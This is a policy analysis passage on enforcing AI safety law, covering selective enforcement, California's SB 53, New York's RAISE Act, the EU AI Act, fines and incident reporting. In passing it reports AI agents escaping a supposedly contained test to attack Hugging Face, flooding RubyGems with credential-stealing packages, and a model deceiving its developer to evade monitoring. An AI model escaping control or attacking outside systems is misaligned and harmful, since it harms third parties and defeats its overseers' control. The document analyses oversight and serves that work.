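When California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, he said his department was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The groups that sued in November did not have to defend singling out one company, because they named five leading developers at once.

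A rule of pursuing known incidents is biased even when officials apply it honestly. They learn of an incident when a victim notices it or the company admits it. A developer that never searches its records will have few known incidents, so it may look safer than one that searches carefully and publishes what it finds.

### Whether people obey law they think is unfair

Selective enforcement could do wider damage if people who think officials use one law unfairly become less willing to respect other laws. Janice Nadler tested this idea in *Flouting the Law* (2005). In her first experiment, people read newspaper stories about either reasonable or plainly unjust laws, then answered a seemingly unrelated questionnaire about everyday offences such as illegal parking, petty theft and copying music. Those who had read about unjust laws said they were more willing to commit these offences. In a second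 experiment, mock jurors who had learned of a legal outcome they thought unjust were more willing to ignore the law when reaching a verdict in a different case.

Nadler measured what people said they would do shortly after reading a story, so the effect on their conduct may be smaller or fade quickly. The stories also concerned unjust laws and outcomes, whereas a pretextual case usually enforces a law that people accept, though they may not accept the reason for enforcing it. Such a case could therefore trouble them less.

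The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since the 1980s that people obey the law largely because they think the authorities are legitimate, and that they judge legitimacy mainly by whether officials treat people fairly. He surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, and their view of the authorities predicted their behaviour better than their estimate of the risk of getting caught. By Tyler's account, an official who hides her reasons risks losing legitimacy even when she wins, because people see neutrality and honesty as part of fair treatment.

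Critics doubt that fair treatment makes people obey the law. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in a 2017 review that law-abiding people may view the police more kindly to begin with, or that a good neighbourhood may produce both the obedience and the kinder view. Experiments have given mixed results. In Queensland, drivers stopped for random breath tests thought better of officers who followed a script designed to be fair and respectful. When researchers tried something similar in Scotland, drivers' satisfaction fell. In a 2022 trial in three American cities, David Weisburd and colleagues found that training officers in fair treatment reduced crime at the places they patrolled by about 14%, but residents there did not see the police as more legitimate. Fairness may therefore have reduced crime for some reason other than the one Tyler gives.

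None of these studies can show how an AI company would react. Its managers and engineers have feelings about the authorities, but they are paid to follow company policy, and the company's lawyers may advise it to comply with a rule that all its employees think is unfair. The closest evidence is a 1996 study of Australian nursing homes by Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite, which found only limited support for the idea that managers who felt fairly treated by inspectors ran homes that complied better.

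Nadler's findings about mock jurors may matter more here than her findings about law-breakers. Many of the state suits could end up before juries, and a juror who thinks an attorney general singled out OpenAI for political reasons might be reluctant to find against the company even on strong evidence. Officials also need public support to pass better laws later.

Polls suggest that most Americans want rules for AI, but that many expect the other party to apply them badly. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Trust in regulators was lower and varied by party. Pew Research Center found the same year, with Trump in office, that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Neither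 survey covered whether an official who fears a catastrophe should sue over a privacy breach, and people who support safety rules in general might still object to that.

### The case for choosing

An attorney general who can bring only two cases out of 19 will leave most violators alone, however the two are chosen. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to act. Heitz and colleagues quote the Court's explanation that an agency must judge, among other things, "whether agency resources are best spent on this violation or another". A company that broke the law also has no strong moral claim to escape because others escaped. If officials had to pursue every violator or none, a small agency could never enforce a widely broken law.

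Danger is a better basis for choosing which violator to pursue than most of the alternatives. Picking the weakest defendant would give large companies an advantage, and picking the most famous would punish success. A lottery would be fair, but it would ignore what officials know about which companies are dangerous. Suppose ten developers have committed the same privacy breach. One has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident this year, the other nine have a 0.1% chance each, and a case halves the risk at the company it targets. A lottery would reduce the combined risk by 0.095 percentage points on average, while a case against the dangerous developer would reduce it by 0.5 points, about five times as much. An official who identified the dangerous developer only half the time, and otherwise picked one of the other nine, would still reduce it by an average of 0.275 points.

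The example assumes the privacy case reduces the danger, which often won't be true. It also assumes she can rank developers by danger better than a lottery would. If she mistakes a company she dislikes for a dangerous one, as some FDIC officials may have done with payday lenders, choosing by danger is still unfair but no longer works better than a lottery.

Heitz and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce favouritism at the EPA that could apply to AI. Congress could specify which violations must lead to enforcement, or it could fund the agency for longer periods, so that politicians have less power over it from year to year. If the regulator had to bring a case whenever an AI agent broke into an outside computer, officials would have little room to spare a developer they favoured. But the rule would also take up lawyers' time with trivial break-ins, and it would do nothing about a developer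 whose most dangerous model has never escaped.

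## Laws that require proof of process in place of proof of harm

An official who fears an AI catastrophe turns to consumer, privacy or permit law because she cannot prove the danger in court. Legislators can instead require developers to test their models, publish the results, report incidents or follow a safety plan, and punish any developer that does not. A developer can breach such a process duty without harming anyone, so the official does not have to prove harm, and she does not need to hide her motive for enforcing it. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws of this kind.

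Suppose a developer promises in its published safety plan that outside biologists will test each new flagship model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A rival then launches early, and the developer releases its own model without the test. To prove the breach, an official needs the plan, the release date and evidence that nobody ran the test. She doesn't have to estimate the chance of an attack, and the developer can't defend itself by showing that the model was harmless. She could also call the broken promise deceptive under consumer law, but she would have to show that the promise mattered to customers.

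### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500m in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn in damage. The incident must involve a model doing certain things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

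The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model is dangerous and how it uses outside testers. SB 53 also requires the company to "comply with" its own framework, so skipping a test it promised there is illegal.

The developer may commit another breach when it releases the model, because it must then publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Falsely claiming that the biologists tested the model would break a separate ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the claim reasonably and in good faith. If the developer admits that they did not test it, the attorney general can use the admission as evidence. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation, so a scientist who had expected to organise the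 test could tell the attorney general that it never took place.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will treat the skipped test much the same way from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments copied much of California's law. They removed the original act's protection for whistleblowers, its annual independent audit and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have given New York more power over a dangerous model, but the state would have had to prove the danger. An audit would have made the skipped test much easier to discover.

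The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its tests. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

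Neither state's law lets the attorney general halt training or release because a developer skipped the test. But SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so California's attorney general could argue that skipping the test was also unfair competition and ask a judge to order the developer to run it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, regardless of what the companies have promised. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological incidents and loss of control among the risks developers must address. A developer that deleted its promise to use outside biologists would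 still have to assess biological risk properly.

Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the duties began in August 2025, but that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could not compel companies to do anything until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

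The AI Office can now demand documents and test models itself. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU when that is necessary and appropriate, without proving that a catastrophe is likely. To fine a developer, the Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A company that skipped a test to keep up with a rival would find it hard to deny this.

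| Law | What an official must prove about the skipped test | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Power to stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The framework promised the test and the developer did not run it | California's attorney general | $1m per violation | None |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | New York's attorney general | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | None based on safety |
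| EU AI Act | The developer did not evaluate the model adequately | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Can keep it off the EU market, but cannot stop training elsewhere |

### The Commission and the research exemption

The first test of the EU's new powers concerns the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic lost control of. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their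 models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet accused either company of a breach.

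The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that a company has not yet put on the market, although it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems, as MLex (2026) reports. OpenAI could argue that it was running a laboratory test and never chose to try its agents on Hugging Face. The Commission could reply that the agents attacked a real company, whatever OpenAI intended. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

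*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Law & AI, offers the Commission another argument. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, during the incident. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act's reporting rules, and that OpenAI then had to report the internal model's actions too. The argument depends partly on luck, because an attack by unreleased models alone might fall outside the rules.

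The exemption would not help the developer that skipped its biology test, because it released the model. The exemption could matter if only the developer's own staff and agents used the model. California might then have the stronger case, since SB 53 also requires the framework to cover risks from internal use.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

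The proposals differ in when the government could act and what it would know by then. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that skipped its biology test would presumably struggle to get approval, and the official would not have to look for the breach.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer that skipped the test might therefore not break any federal rule, and the regulator would have to rely more on its own judgement of the danger. The developer would be more likely to dispute that judgement than a missing test record.

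The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice if nobody had run a test. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, so it comes closest to controlling training. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. An official who was worried about a model in December 2026 could not use any of these powers and would have to use existing laws or wait.

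### What the fines would change

The fines under the state laws are too small to deter a large developer. The company in an earlier example earns $40m a day from a model, so SB 53's maximum fine equals 36 minutes of revenue. If skipping the biology test let the company launch a week earlier and earn an extra $20m, it would still gain $19m after paying the full fine. The maximum EU fine would be about $438m, or 11 days of revenue, so the expected fine would exceed the $20m gain if the company thought it had more than about a 5% chance of paying it.

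California legislators cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10m to $1m while considering the bill, according to the State Assembly's analysis. New York cut its maximum fines from $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. Even a $10m fine would have left the company in the example with half its extra revenue, although bad publicity might have cost it more.

Because SB 53's fines are so low, the attorney general may still prefer to use consumer law, even though SB 53 targets catastrophic risk more directly. Suppose the developer falsely told 100,000 customers that biologists had tested its model. Under SB 53, the attorney general could seek at most $1m for that statement. If a court counted each misled customer as a violation of the unfair-competition law, he could seek $2,500 for each, or $250m in total. He would then have a financial reason to present a case about catastrophic risk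 as one about misled customers.

### Gaps and paperwork

SB 53 would often not require developers to report the kind of incident that worried officials most in 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that three of the four categories require physical harm or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face killed and injured nobody. Public information also doesn't show whether the internal model mainly responsible was trained with enough computing power for SB 53 to cover it.

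New York sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but defines an incident the same way. The EU's definition has similar problems, although the Commission's guidelines extend it to serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about one in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

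Legislators can fix many of these gaps. The institute recommends that California require reports of any escape or autonomous cyberattack, even if it causes no harm, and that reporting cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, regardless of the computing power used to train them. It is much easier to determine whether an agent broke into another company's computers than whether a catastrophe has become more likely. A New Jersey bill, A5090, would go further and let the attorney general seek penalties whenever a developer's AI system engages in criminal conduct. A developer could then be penalized for the break-in itself, even if its paperwork was in order.

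A company can also avoid breaching a process duty by promising less. SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard, and a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Before skipping the biology test, a developer could replace its promise to use outside biologists with a promise of "appropriate expert review", and an official would then find it hard to prove a breach.

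Legislators could stop this by specifying the test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. A developer might comply fully by running a required test that no longer reveals what its newest model can do. A broad duty to make models safe would adapt better, but officials would need expertise to enforce it, and the developer could call its own experts to say it had done enough. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with broad principles and close oversight, then adding more specific rules as regulators learn.

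That oversight requires staff, and The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 when the EU's enforcement powers began. California's law sends incident reports to the state's emergency office but gives the office no power of its own to demand further records, so a serious investigation depends on the attorney general.

Planning duties can still do some good. In a 2007 study of about 31,000 American factories, the economist Lori Bennear found that releases of toxic chemicals fell more where states required factories to examine their processes and plan how to reduce pollution. The laws generally did not require factories to cut releases by a set amount, but factories had to report their releases every year, so managers and neighbours could see whether the plans were working. AI developers have no equivalent measure of catastrophic risk, so a poor plan may look successful until something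 goes wrong.

These laws are also politically vulnerable. According to Cooley, the White House was urging Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws, and a federal law to that effect could displace SB 53 before California had much experience enforcing it. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Waiting for a better law therefore makes sense for an official only if legislators are likely to pass one.

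### Whether lesser cases lead to better laws

A case over a lesser violation could make a better law more likely by forcing a company to reveal facts, or less likely if legislators conclude that officials already have the problem under control. Richman and Stuntz worry that lesser charges leave legislators uninformed, which supports the second possibility. Both have happened in other industries.

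American officials relied on a lesser charge against an unsafe drug before Congress passed a law that addressed drug safety directly. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its manufacturer had dissolved in a poisonous chemical without testing its safety. Federal law did not require safety tests, so officials could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The agriculture secretary told Congress that if the company had called the product a solution, the government would have had no power to seize it. In June 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

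Officials had used a labelling rule to get a poison off the shelves, and they gave Congress a reason to change the law by explaining how lucky they were that the rule applied. But the deaths probably did far more than the labelling charge to pass the reform bill, which had been before Congress since 1933. An official who acts before an AI catastrophe won't be able to cite such deaths as a reason for reform.

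Regulating tobacco took much longer. Minnesota sued cigarette companies in 1994, largely under consumer-protection and antitrust law, and its case made public millions of pages of internal documents about smoking and nicotine. Congress considered a national settlement that would have included federal regulation of tobacco, but a Senate bill failed in June 1998. That November, 46 states settled with the largest companies for about $206bn over 25 years and new limits on advertising. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco until 2009, in an act that cited a federal judge's 2006 racketeering ruling against the companies. The lawsuits supplied evidence for the eventual law, but the money and promises in the 1998 settlement may have reduced the pressure to pass it sooner.

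In privacy, officials openly chose enforcement over legislation. In 2000, a majority of the Federal Trade Commission's members asked Congress for an online privacy law. The next year a new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for one and promised to increase the agency's privacy resources by 50%. The commission then brought many cases against companies that broke their privacy promises, but by 2025 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law. The commission's cases do not explain the whole delay, since companies' opposition and disputes over whether to override state laws also contributed.

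The Boeing case shows why prosecutors should not get too much credit for legal reform. Congress tightened aircraft certification in December 2020, after the crash investigations but before the Justice Department charged Boeing with fraud.

California offers some early evidence about AI. In Executive Order N-9-26, the governor asked state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including a definition of reportable incidents that would cover an escape like the one at OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face prompted that request, and OpenAI had disclosed the attack before any state sued over it. But the attorney general's investigation also found how many losses of control the company had not disclosed, and he published the figures in his complaint. If he had settled confidentially before filing, legislators rewriting the reporting rule might never have known how many incidents it needed to cover.
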